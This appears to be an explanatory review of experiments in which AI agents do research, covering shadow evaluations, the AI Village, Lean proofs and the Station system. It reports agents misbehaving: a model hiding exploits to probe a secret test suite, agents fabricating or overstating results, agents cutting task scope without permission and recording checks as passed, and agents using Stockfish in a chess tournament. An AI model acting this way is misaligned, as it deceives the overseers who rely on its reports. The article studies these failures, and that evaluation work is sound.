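A lack of money or time didn't stop the agents either. Each had more than $1,700 left, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee had rejected the paper again. The agents could look up their remaining budgets and often did, but Kirgis and colleagues think the agents didn't understand how much they could do with what was left. An agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it learned about deadlines from text written by people, who work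 much more slowly.

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that a larger budget would have changed the outcome, because the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' reasoning and their choice of data and experiments. The unused credit could still have paid for stronger tests of the rejected hypotheses if the agents had recognized the need for them.

### The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. The agent had the same time and model budget, and if it stopped with time and money left, a second copy of the model reviewed the paper and the scaffold sent the agent back to work with the review.

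This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours it couldn't use. It spent most of those two days trying different hypotheses, and began to test one on a larger scale only after most of the money was gone. It used the last few hundred dollars to write a couple of drafts. The final paper had badly formatted figures, no appendices and no new contribution.

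The agent did clearly better than the Opus agent in its choice of data. The Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes, whereas this agent found and used a real dataset whose contents had changed over time or between settings. It also registered its hypotheses before testing them and reported a negative result honestly.

The rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures. It also makes them harder to explain by how much the agents spent, because one agent stopped with most of its money unspent and the other ran out, yet neither adequately tested its best hypothesis. Both misjudged when an idea deserved a larger experiment. But the rerun added only one run on one of the two questions, and Kirgis and colleagues spent less time improving the Codex scaffold than they had spent on OpenClaw.

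### What the coauthors had predicted

Before the main runs, twelve coauthors who knew the scaffold but not the research questions recorded their predictions. Their median estimates were a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept and a 60% chance that the agent would meet a more moderate standard, such as impressing the reviewer without producing an acceptable paper. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents met the moderate standard, because the reviewers were interested in a few minor findings.

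The coauthors were right about some details. Ten of the twelve expected the agent to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and seven thought a failure would come mainly from a lack of creativity or judgment. They were too pessimistic about engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered that question expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but it never did. Seven expected it to select results that suited its argument, and four expected it to misreport an experiment.

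According to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a research newsletter, both median forecasts "held up". But two papers are too few to confirm a forecast of 30%. If each paper independently had probability *a* of acceptance, the probability of two rejections was (1 − *a*)<sup>2</sup>.

| Forecast chance of acceptance | Probability of two rejections |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 30% | 49% |
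| 50% | 25% |
| 95% | 0.25% |

The two rejections are strong evidence against one coauthor's estimate of a 95% chance of acceptance, but they barely distinguish a 10% chance from a 30% chance. The outcomes probably weren't independent, since the same model and scaffold produced both papers, and this makes the rejections even less informative. The scores alone can't show how often such agents would succeed. The logs are more useful because they show two agents with different questions making the same kind of mistake within the first day.

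### Whether this was reward hacking

Kirgis and colleagues use "reward hacking" only for deceiving the verifier, and they found no significant case of it. Some collaborators, however, thought the agents came close when they settled early on a negative result.

The first point in favor of the collaborators' view is that the agent had to submit a paper. A negative result was an easy way to meet this requirement, because every failed experiment became material for the paper. Whenever the referee objected, the agent could weaken a claim instead of finding a better method. An agent trying only to finish with something defensible would have acted in much the same way.

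But this didn't earn the agents a high score. Their own referee rejected every draft, and they had given up the positive claims that reviewers would probably have liked best. METR (2026) uses a similar definition in its own tests, counting as cheating any behaviour that improves a model's result by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. The agents in the shadow evaluations did break rules on exploration and paper length, but this didn't improve their results, and the extra page alone would have disqualified both papers. By either definition, the early retreat to a negative result was poor research, not reward hacking.

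The requirement to submit a paper may explain why an agent with no detector wrote up a negative result at the end of the run, but it doesn't explain why the agent settled on that result on the first day, when it still had time and money to try something else.

In one of METR's scored tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret test suite. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. In the TabPFN rerun, the same model registered its hypotheses and reported that they had failed. One possible reason is that an open-ended question has no hidden answer to extract. A single run can't establish this, and METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats.

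Agents are not reliably honest on open-ended questions, though. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a later experiment in which nine frontier agents wrote follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, based on unpublished research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

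One reason for the difference may be that the main agent in the shadow evaluations was instructed to double-check its subagents' work. In the logs, subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft. Without that instruction, some of these errors might have reached the papers. The two experiments also used different fields and different checks, so nobody can say how much the instruction contributed. Kirgis and colleagues' finding comes from a few runs in which one agent was checking the others, so it is not good evidence that research agents in general would be as honest.

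### Biases and disagreements

The experiment consisted of five runs on two questions: the two pilots, the two main runs and the rerun. The original authors scored only the main runs, and the reviewers weren't independent of the study. Nguyen and Africa coauthored the paper that reports it, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team that designed it, also coauthored the original TabPFN paper.

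One of Africa's comments shows how a reviewer's own work can affect their judgment. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but the assignment had never mentioned that point. Africa marked this as a side comment that wouldn't belong in a formal review. The main objections don't depend on it, since a reader who had never seen the original papers could still object that six failed signals don't prove impossibility, or that a detector's advantage had largely disappeared on real data.

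Outside experts can check the Personas judgment because Kirgis and colleagues released the materials from that run. They withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for TabPFN because the original paper was still unpublished in August. Readers therefore have to rely largely on the published review for the TabPFN score, the lower of the two.

The core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence any time soon, and a failure by the agents fits that view. Several of the team's decisions favoured the agents, including the extra day and the prompts added after the pilots to prevent known mistakes. Its reading of the logs is more open to bias, because the team had to decide which behaviours counted as failures, and it acknowledges that it may have noticed the failures it expected more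 readily. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team says it wants "adversarial collaborators" in the core team for future evaluations.

The coauthors disagree about why the agents failed, and the logs and reviews offer some evidence. A lack of ideas seems unlikely, because the reviewers found the first hypotheses interesting. Some coauthors blame faulty reasoning, and inferring impossibility from six failures is plainly a reasoning error. The agents could also have started over with subagents that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely did, which fits lock-in to an early belief. An experiment could help separate these explanations by giving a new agent the question and the remaining budget at the fourteenth hour, without the first agent's conclusions. If the new agent made progress, lock-in would be the better explanation. If it rejected its own ideas just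 as quickly, the problem would lie in how the model judges evidence.

### Criticism of the scaffold and planned follow-ups

The most specific published criticism comes from Cong Lu, a co-creator of the AI Scientist who now works at the start-up Recursive Superintelligence. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story, reports that Lu found the work interesting but thought the system had too few guardrails. Lu thought a more restrictive scaffold, like the AI Scientist's, could easily have fixed some of the problems. Sayash Kapoor, one of the study's leaders, replied that the team had tried to give the agents a fair chance and had even extended the deadline.

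Lu's criticism is plausible for some of the failures. A program can enforce a page limit or, as in the Codex rerun, prevent an agent from stopping early. Small changes to a scaffold can also have large effects on scores. MINT describes a test by OpenAI researchers on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the scaffold kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Before the runs, the coauthors were asked whether a stronger scaffold could prevent a failure to meet even the moderate standard. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

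On the other hand, OpenClaw is good enough for some long projects. In an earlier study by the same group, an agent using OpenClaw and Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. It is also unclear how a stricter scaffold would help an agent recognise that a dataset is unsuitable or that an idea deserves another attempt. Neither the Codex rerun nor Fable 5's changes solved those problems, but nobody has yet given these two research questions to an agent using a scaffold like the one Lu recommends.

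Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment on more papers, using better scaffolds and GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is difficult to test because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and the group was still seeking suitable access in August. According to Huxiu, the group was already testing better models and collecting more papers by then, but no follow-up results appear to have been published by mid-October. Arvind Narayanan, another leader of the study, wrote on X that he was "very open" to the limits on judgment and creativity shifting quickly, MINT reports.

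## Easier substitutes in other agent experiments

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, so we can't tell from their logs how often agents answer an easier question than the one they were given. Other experiments in 2025 and 2026 gave agents different kinds of goals, some much vaguer and some specified almost line by line. Agents narrowed or changed the task in many of these runs, but some stayed on the question and failed for other reasons.

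### A leader for the AI Village

In the AI Village, agents built on models from several companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer and internet access. The staff set a new goal every few weeks and mostly leave the agents to pursue it. On 26 May 2026, the staff asked four agents to fine-tune their own leader, a model that would decide what the group worked on next and how. The message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Finetune your leader!* (2026), encouraged the agents to take their time, discuss what kind of leader they wanted and keep training until they were happy with it. The only test of success was a unanimous vote among the agents.

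According to AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, GPT-5.5 first defined the leader as a manager who delegates tasks and has no vision of its own. Claude Opus 4.7 then suggested a base model with 8 billion parameters, which would be quick to train. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed a larger one, but Opus ignored this, assumed that GPT-5.5 agreed on the smaller model, and told Kimi K2.6 that the group had nearly reached a consensus.

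The agents started with 35 training examples and never had more than 89, although training even a simple behaviour usually takes hundreds or thousands. An early version failed in the Village because it never found the tool for sending a chat message. The agents trained about ten more versions and reluctantly voted for the one with the best scores on their own tests. When the staff deployed it on the third day, it wrote out commands instead of carrying them out. A staff member then told the agents to stop training small models and use Kimi K2.6, the most capable model they could fine-tune.

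Starting with a small model is normal practice, because early mistakes then waste less time and compute. But the agents stayed with small models until a person intervened, and their tests measured how well the leader phrased its directives, not whether it could operate in the Village. Some of the trouble was poor engineering. For instance, the training examples looked nothing like the long prompts the leader would receive once deployed.

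The narrow definition of leadership is harder to attribute to a lack of skill or knowledge. When the staff asked separate copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash about good leadership, both argued against micromanagement. AI Village suggests that a model trained as an assistant may do the smallest version of a task that a person could have meant, or that dozens of hours in the Village may have changed what the agents wanted from a leader. One run isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

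The day-by-day account published by AI Digest comes from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and may contain errors. It agrees with the staff's account that the agents began with a very small model and changed course only when a person told them to.

### The Village's record in 2025

The Village's agents had made the opposite mistake a year earlier, when they designed their own experiment on human participants for one goal. They first planned 90 conditions and more than 200 participants, along with a laboratory and funding they didn't have. If each person took part in only one condition, 200 people would have meant about two per condition, far too few to compare the conditions.

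In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky reports that the agents eventually recruited 39 people, almost without human help, but that their experiment had no control condition. They could therefore describe how people responded but couldn't tell whether the treatment caused the response. The omission looks more like poor experimental design than a switch to an easier question, since a control group is usually no harder to run than any other group.

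Other agents met the wording of a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. Gemini 3 Pro, asked to empty its inbox, archived every email at once. In a chess tournament among the agents, the only ones to deliver checkmate took their moves from Stockfish, a chess program. This is close to reward hacking, because the tournament was supposed to compare the agents' own play.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 left their assigned goals altogether to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. A supervisor can notice this more easily than an agent narrowing its question, because the work has no apparent connection to the assignment.

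Tekofsky reports a clear improvement over the year. GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals for spreadsheets, and Gemini 3 Pro kept working after setbacks that had made Gemini 2.5 Pro give up. When the agents built a museum about the Village, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 18 exhibits and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8. But even the late-2025 agents often became less effective after they had done the most obvious tasks. The agents of May 2026 kept working on their leader for three days but never reconsidered what a leader should be. The record shows that agents have improved mainly at staying on task, which is a different ability from choosing a good interpretation of the task.

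The Village had only one copy of each model, each with its own accumulated memory, so an agent's habits may have come from its history. The agents also influenced one another. Tekofsky therefore treats these events as proof that a behaviour can happen, not as measurements of how often it does.

### Mathematical statements with a gap

An agent can answer an easier question even when the original is a precise mathematical statement. Researchers often translate AI-generated proofs into Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A proof that passes proves the statement written in Lean, but that statement may differ from the question people had in mind.

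For example, suppose someone colours every whole number with one of a fixed number of colours. A mathematician asks whether there must be two numbers *x* and *y* such that *x*, *y*, *x* + *y* and *xy* all have the same colour. Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If the formal statement doesn't exclude 0, an agent can choose

*x* = *y* = 0.

All four numbers are then 0, so they have the same colour. The checker accepts this one-line proof, but the proof doesn't help answer the mathematician's question.

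*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI systems, gives a real example of a gap, which its reviewers caught when considering Vaught's conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many different countable structures can satisfy a given set of axioms. One form of it states that this number is never strictly between the size of the set of whole numbers and the size of the set of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, states that no size lies between those two. Anyone who assumes the hypothesis can prove that form of the conjecture immediately, without learning anything about the structures, and a checker would accept the proof as long as it stated the assumption. The reviewers rejected the problem in that form.

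It can also be unclear whether a problem has already been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected problems posed by Paul Erdős on a website. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. Some of these already had published solutions that the site hadn't recorded, and mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had solved. GPT-5 helped to find published solutions to ten of them. The model was searching the literature and reported its results as literature findings, so it stayed on the task.

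In a larger case study in 2026, Google's Gemini screened 700 of the conjectures that Bloom's site labelled open, and human experts then evaluated the results. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the study classified 13 conjectures as addressed. Five had seemingly new solutions that the AI produced on its own, and eight already had solutions in the literature.

Finding an old solution is useful, but the question it answers is whether anyone has already solved the problem. A report that AI had "solved 13 open problems" would count eight solutions found in the literature as new mathematics. A proof checker would not reveal this, because it accepts any valid proof, old or new. *From Solvers to Research* also warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 mix two kinds of result and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

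In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved two Erdős problems, and another AI system, Harmonic's Aristotle, translated the proofs into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of the problems, 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other, 728, had been open, so the model did what was asked, although the problem was minor and known methods were enough to solve it. But anyone who tries hundreds of problems and reports the successes will mostly report the easiest ones, so the successes are little evidence of how a model would do on the problems that remain.

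Agents have less room to choose a convenient statement when someone else has already set it. LeanMarathon, another system that *From Solvers to Research* describes, produced complete Lean proofs of seven theorems related to four Erdős problems. The theorems came from two existing papers, so a reader can compare the Lean versions with the originals.

### Papers on questions the agents chose

Agents that write whole papers may choose the question as well as the method. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three agents only the names of fields, such as computer vision or operating-system design. The agents were Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5). Each made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers in total. In every run, the agent knew its hardware and time limits when it proposed an idea and wrote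 a plan. It then did the experiments and wrote the paper.

Nobody had assigned the agents a question, so Zhang and colleagues compared each agent's work with its own plan. Two of them examined every paper together with its code and results. In 28 of the 117 cases, the work departed from the plan or from the paper's claims, for instance because the agent never ran a planned comparison. They judged 58 papers to be underpowered, meaning that the experiments were too limited, perhaps with one small dataset where the field would expect several.

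| Agent | Experiments planned per run | Work departed from plan or paper | Experiments too limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10.6 | 7 of 39 | 10 of 39 |
| Codex | 5.7 | 8 of 39 | 16 of 39 |
| Kimi Code | 13.2 | 13 of 39 | 32 of 39 |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments and most often failed to carry them out. Codex planned fewer than half as many, so it had less to drop. It often narrowed its question openly and at the start. At least eight of its 39 titles contain the word "pilot", "proxy" or "feasibility", including one with the phrase "12-Item Executable Pilot". Readers can see from such a title that the study is small, so the agent has not passed it off as a large one. But comparing the work with the plan doesn't show whether the agent chose a small question because it was valuable or because it was easy to finish.

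In a more serious case, Claude Code studied whether the order and repetition of a compiler's optimization steps matter. Its paper claimed to have tested this on 87 programs, but its files contained results for only 20. The smaller experiment might have been reasonable if described honestly, but the paper presented it as evidence for the broader claim. Zhang and colleagues note that the discrepancy became clear only when they inspected the code and outputs.

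Some of the 28 departures could be what Trehan and Chopra call "implementation drift", in which agents under pressure switch to simpler methods than they had planned. We can't tell how many from the count, because it also includes bugs, forgotten steps and invented results. In one Kimi Code paper, the program generated its "results" by adding random variation to numbers the agent wrote into the code. This is fabrication, since the agent did not carry out even an easier experiment. In another, on scheduling work across processors, the code had bugs in a central part of the method and did not match the paper's description. Lack of skill explains the bugs better than a preference for an easier question does.

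The agents' choice of programming language suggests a milder form of substitution. They wrote in Python, with some shell scripts, and never used C, C++, Rust or Go, even for operating-system design, where researchers would normally use such a language to change the system itself. In one Codex paper on memory caching, a self-described "Simulator-Backed Trace Study", the agent tested its idea on recorded activity in a simulator. Simulation is a respectable method in this field, but its results still need to be confirmed on a real machine.

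Some agents kept to their question but produced weak evidence. Claude Code investigated when algorithms for finding causes in data disagree. It found that checks on the data's distribution detected violated assumptions fairly reliably, while checks on the causal structure did little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues considered this a useful insight into the question the agent had chosen, but found the paper unconvincing because its results were weak and its experimental settings were chaotic.

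When Codex repeated the eight fields that needed GPUs, using eight newer chips instead of one older one, its average review score fell from about 4.5 to 4.3 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents were limited by their ability to design experiments. The rerun involved only Codex, which plans small studies, so it is weaker evidence about Kimi Code, whose plans were overambitious.

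### Narrowing a fully specified task

A vague assignment can't explain the failures in *Into the Unknown*, where agents wrote follow-ups to scientists' papers. Welleck and colleagues had each scientist list the conditions a follow-up had to meet, and gave the agents the full list in advance, along with the original paper, its code and its data. The agents had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the scaffold restarted it and had it review its work. This was repeated until the agent judged its submission complete, up to a maximum of five times.

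The team then read the logs of 64 runs by seven of the nine agents, looking for three behaviours it had defined beforehand. In 21 runs, the agent reduced the scope of the task without permission, for example by making an easier comparison or pursuing a narrower objective. In 34 runs, it recognised that it had not met a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a poor solution instead of trying to fix it. In 58 runs, it accepted inadequate checks of its own work. A run could show more than one behaviour. Claude Opus 5 made the first pass through the logs, and three team members reviewed each of its 192 verdicts, disagreeing at first about 36.

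The table, compiled from the team's list of runs, shows the first two behaviours by agent.

| Agent | Runs examined | Reduced the scope | Left a known shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rarely reduced the scope, so not every agent does this regularly. The list omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose papers met the largest shares of the scientists' conditions, so the rate for the newest models could be even lower.

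The task also made a difference. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reduced scope on only one problem, which asked for a single mathematical framework that would cover a family of image-processing algorithms and reveal a new one. Agents reduced the scope in five of the six runs examined on this problem. In the sixth, Opus 4.8 showed that different methods gave almost identical numbers and used this to support a claim that they were mathematically equivalent. Numerical agreement is a good test of the code, but methods that agree on every case tested can still differ on others. The auditors classed this as inadequate checking, though the agent had also substituted an easier kind of evidence for a derivation.

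Welleck and colleagues class five of their 15 tasks as exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. By the team's list, agents reduced the scope in 7 of 22 runs on these tasks and in 14 of 42 runs on the other ten, about a third in both groups. If the lack of a metric to improve were the main cause, the rate should have been higher on the exploratory tasks. The sample is small, though, and the other ten tasks are a mixed group. The scientists had also written down conditions for both groups, which may have removed much of the difference.

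In one of the reductions, Opus 4.8 had to test a method for simulating quantum systems on four benchmarks and two hardware layouts. It skipped the first layout for the two most computationally demanding benchmarks, arguing that the results would be identical to results it already had, and noted this in its log. It had confirmed the same equivalence on the other two benchmarks, so the argument may well be right, but the scientist had asked for the runs themselves. The agent's completeness check then covered only the second layout, and the agent recorded a pass for both.

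At least one of the 21 reductions was harmless. In another run, Opus 4.8 tested a baseline once instead of the required ten times, but the baseline was deterministic, so nine more tests would have given the same result.

An agent can also narrow a study by accident. Fable 5 planned to test four versions of a quantum method at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. Fable 5 then built its completeness check from the same faulty schedule, so the check showed that all 41 scheduled runs had finished. A check based on the original plan would have found the four missing runs. Nothing suggests that Fable 5 preferred the smaller experiment.

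Five of the runs by GPT-5.6 Sol showed none of the three behaviours. Their papers still fell short of the scientists' conditions, as did the other 130 in the experiment. The grading was strict, since a paper had to satisfy every condition, but a changed question is a poor explanation for these five failures, and limited skill is a better one.

Another GPT-5.6 Sol run is harder to classify. The agent had to find a better way to describe each atom's surroundings in a metal, in order to predict energies and forces. Its method beat the existing one when fitted to 80% of the data but lost when fitted to all of it. It also needed more data than the scientist's target allowed and did worse on three other metals. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote a paper reporting these failures. The auditors counted this as giving up too early. But the agent had kept the original objective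 and did not claim to have met it, so a reader would know that the scientist's question was still open.

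## Keeping an agent on the question

Kirgis and colleagues' 48-hour exploration rule did not stop their agents from settling on a conclusion too early. In October 2026, Du and Chung reported a test of two stricter measures in Station. One agent acts as a Supervisor and holds the others to the research directions they have chosen. Every agent must also regularly review its own work as an outside expert would, a step called Meta Reflection. With both measures in place, Station's agents found 62.7% of the results that human researchers had reported on the same questions. This is the most direct test so far of a remedy for drifting to easier questions, although it can't show which measure helped.

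### The Supervisor

A Station run starts with six agents. Three use Gemini 3.1 Pro, two use Claude Opus 4.8 and one uses GPT-5.5. In each round, or tick, every agent reads an update and replies once. The agents describe their experiments to a coding assistant, which runs them and reports back. A new agent works alone for its first 20 ticks and has to leave after 150, when another agent with the same model replaces it.

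When a GPT agent publishes a paper inside Station and there is no Supervisor yet, it takes on the role. It can then no longer run experiments or publish. Its work with each agent goes as follows:

1. It asks the agent for a proposal that names a research direction, explains why a serious human researcher would care about it, reviews related papers in Station and gives a timetable. The agent must promise to stay with the direction for at least 60 ticks.
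2. It approves the proposal unless a required part is missing or the direction clearly has nothing to do with the task.
3. It usually checks in every 10 ticks, asking what the agent has done and what it will do next.
4. If the agent wants to change direction early, the Supervisor refuses unless continuing is impossible, for instance because an essential software package is unavailable. Bugs and negative results are not sufficient reasons.
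5. After the 60 ticks, the agent can extend its promise or propose something new.

The Supervisor is not allowed to suggest research questions or technical changes, so the agents keep their independence. But the same rule means it enforces whatever direction an agent chose, even if that direction answers an easier question than the one assigned.

### Meta Reflection

Every 50 ticks, each agent must stop for three turns of reflection. Station runs these turns on GPT-5.5, whatever model the agent normally uses, because Du and Chung had found GPT agents more rigorous and more neutral about the value of research. The model must write as a leading human expert reviewing the agent's record, and must not make excuses for the agent or claim that something is impossible in general. The TabPFN agent reached that kind of conclusion on its first day.

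Station then picks one of 11 sets of questions at random. One set covers whether the agent dismissed a whole class of methods after a single failed run. Another covers whether it is jumping between directions or stuck in a hopeless one. A set on reward hacking covers what the people who set the task wanted to learn, and whether the agent is producing endless minor analyses to look productive. The agent then usually has to save the advice in its notes or standing instructions so it can still use the advice many ticks later.

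An agent has to reflect only about three times over its lifetime, so it may never get the questions that would have exposed its mistake.

### How the scoring worked

Du and Chung used three rediscovery tasks, in which agents are scored on how many of a paper's withheld findings they find again. The source papers were chosen for oral presentation at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025 or 2026. One question is whether a neural network trained to solve box-pushing puzzles forms internal plans. Another is whether a language model's outputs have low-rank structure, meaning that a few underlying patterns account for most of their variation. The third is how recurrent neural networks (RNNs) represent time. The agents received each question and the experimental materials, but had no web access.

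Du and Chung's list for each paper had 10 to 12 claims. One claim from the puzzle paper is that the network plans forward from the boxes and backward from their targets at the same time. A claim counted as found only if the final report stated it, gave specific evidence for it and didn't contradict it elsewhere, with no credit for a partial match.

Station ran three times on each task. A separate agent wrote three reports from the records of each run, and GPT-5.5 graded each report three times, so a run's score is the average of nine gradings. For comparison, Codex Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2, which searches through experiments in four fixed stages, ran on the same tasks. AI Scientist-v2 ran separately with each of three models, so the table gives its scores as a range.

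| Task | Claims | Station | Station at tick 100 | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle-solving network | 11 | 75.8% | 72.4% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Low-rank structure in language models | 12 | 70.4% | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Time in RNNs | 10 | 41.9% | 40.7% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

On the low-rank task, all the systems showed that the structure exists. Station's agents usually went on to examine whether a relation learned from one set of continuations also holds for others, and recovered 93% of the claims about this. The other systems recovered at most 14% of them, because they mostly kept describing the structure they had already found. No system did well on claims about what the structure can be used for, and Station recovered 19% of those.

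### What the two mechanisms added

To measure the effect of the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, Du and Chung removed both and ran the planning task three more times. The share of the 11 claims that agents recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, or from about 8.3 claims to 6.4. The drop was largest for claims about intervention. To establish these, an agent has to find traces of a plan inside the network, then change them to see whether the network behaves differently. Without the two mechanisms, agents tended to keep looking for traces and often failed to connect them to the question of planning.

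Without the mechanisms, Station found two fewer claims, a substantial loss, but still three times as many as the best competing system. The mechanisms account for about 18 of the 57 percentage points by which Station led that system, so most of the lead on this task came from something else. Du and Chung don't claim to know what it was, but it could be the mixture of models, the papers that agents write for one another, or the freedom of several agents to follow different judgments.

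The agents' behaviour did change in the intended direction. With the mechanisms, they spent an average of 67.0 ticks on a project, compared with 55.5 without them. After 71.7% of 92 reflections, the agent's next experiments deepened or checked its existing work. The second figure is hard to interpret because many of those agents were probably still bound by their promise to the Supervisor and couldn't have changed direction.

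Station had also made nearly all of its findings by tick 100, when an agent could have completed at most one 60-tick commitment. The remaining 200 ticks raised average recovery by only 1.5 points. The mechanisms may have helped early on, but these results give little reason to think that repeated long commitments keep producing deeper findings.

### From walls to boxes

In the planning task, reflection brought one agent closer to the question while letting it keep most of its work. The agent had developed a method for analysing how the puzzle-solving network updates its information about walls and corridors. Walls never move, so this had little to do with planning. During Meta Reflection the agent recognised the problem and applied the same method to the boxes, to study how a change in their positions affects the network's plan.

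On the RNN task, the mechanisms did not bring the agents back in this way. The source paper explains how networks represent inputs over time and how they forget them, but the agents often concentrated on improving the memory of networks with limited capacity. Memory performance gave them a clear number to improve, and Du and Chung regard this as an example of the streetlight effect. The agents recovered 54% of the claims about the trade-off between remembering more features and remembering them for longer, but only 7% of those about nonlinear networks, which can drop outdated information abruptly.

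The problem may have grown during the runs. At tick 100, the agents had recovered 26% of the claims about nonlinear networks and 44% of those about the trade-off. By the end, the first figure had fallen and the second had risen. This could be chance, since there were only three runs and they differed widely, or the final reports may have omitted earlier findings. But it is also what we would expect if the agents moved further towards the part of the question that had a score.

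Du and Chung point out that improving memory is scientifically valuable, so the mechanisms may not have discouraged it. Most of the reflection questions are about whether the work is novel, important or well planned. Work on memory could meet all of these criteria without explaining how the networks represent time.

The agents also remained poor at judging what is valuable. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The author thought they concentrated on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. The sample leaves out the proposals that matched the paper, which were probably among the best, so it understates the average quality. But the Supervisor's rules required an agent with one of the weak proposals to work on it for 60 ticks.

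### How reliable the result is

People had worded the questions and supplied the materials, including trained networks for two of the tasks, so the agents did not have to turn a vague topic into something they could investigate. The planning question was whether the network forms plans and how these guide its behaviour, which already suggests finding plans and then changing them. Recovery was lowest on the RNN task, where the agents had to create the networks themselves.

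Some of the models may have seen a source paper during training, since their knowledge ends between January 2025 and January 2026 and the planning paper appeared in April 2025. But the competing systems used models from the same families and found little, and models asked directly did not produce most of the findings. A remembered finding also needed experimental evidence to count. Having seen a paper might still have helped an agent recognise a promising direction.

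A larger budget does not explain Station's lead. Du and Chung ran each competing system until its experiments had taken at least as long as Station's average, which was about 44 hours on the planning task. Station wrote about twice as much text as Codex on that task, but it had already recovered 72.4% of the claims by tick 100, when it had written no more than Codex. In most of its configurations, AI Scientist-v2 wrote more text than Station.

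GPT-5.5 graded the reports and had also helped to produce them. To check its grading, an author of the planning paper graded six reports without knowing which system had written them or how the model had scored them. The author agreed with the majority of the model's gradings on 64 of 66 judgments. Many of these judgments were probably easy, because four of the six reports came from systems that found little. The grading for the other two tasks was not checked this way.

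Stephen Chung is an author of both the Station study and the planning paper. Du and Chung wrote the list of claims before the runs and published the reports, which limits the room for favouritism, and every system received the same question. Station also led clearly on the two tasks whose source papers Chung did not write. However, the runs without the two mechanisms, the blind grading and the rating of proposals all used the planning task. Du and Chung identify the grader only as an author of the planning paper, so readers can't judge how independent the grader was.

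### Two questions without a source paper

A rediscovery score doesn't count new findings, however good, so Du and Chung also gave Station two questions without a list of expected answers. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model through unrelated data. For example, a model that prefers cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats too.

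The agents trained the second model with LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it changes a model only through small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how complex the change can be. The agents found that as the rank increased, the preference grew stronger and then weaker. They traced most of the effect to a few directions in the model's early layers, then restored the preference at a high rank by training only those layers. In a later check by Du and Chung, training only those layers raised the model's preference for cats from 4% to 30%. Each experiment followed from the one before, and the two mechanisms are meant to encourage this kind of persistence.

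Human researchers independently reported the same rise and fall, but later work cited by Du and Chung found that it disappears with enough data and a learning rate chosen for each rank. The agents had persisted with a real observation without knowing how much it depended on their training settings.

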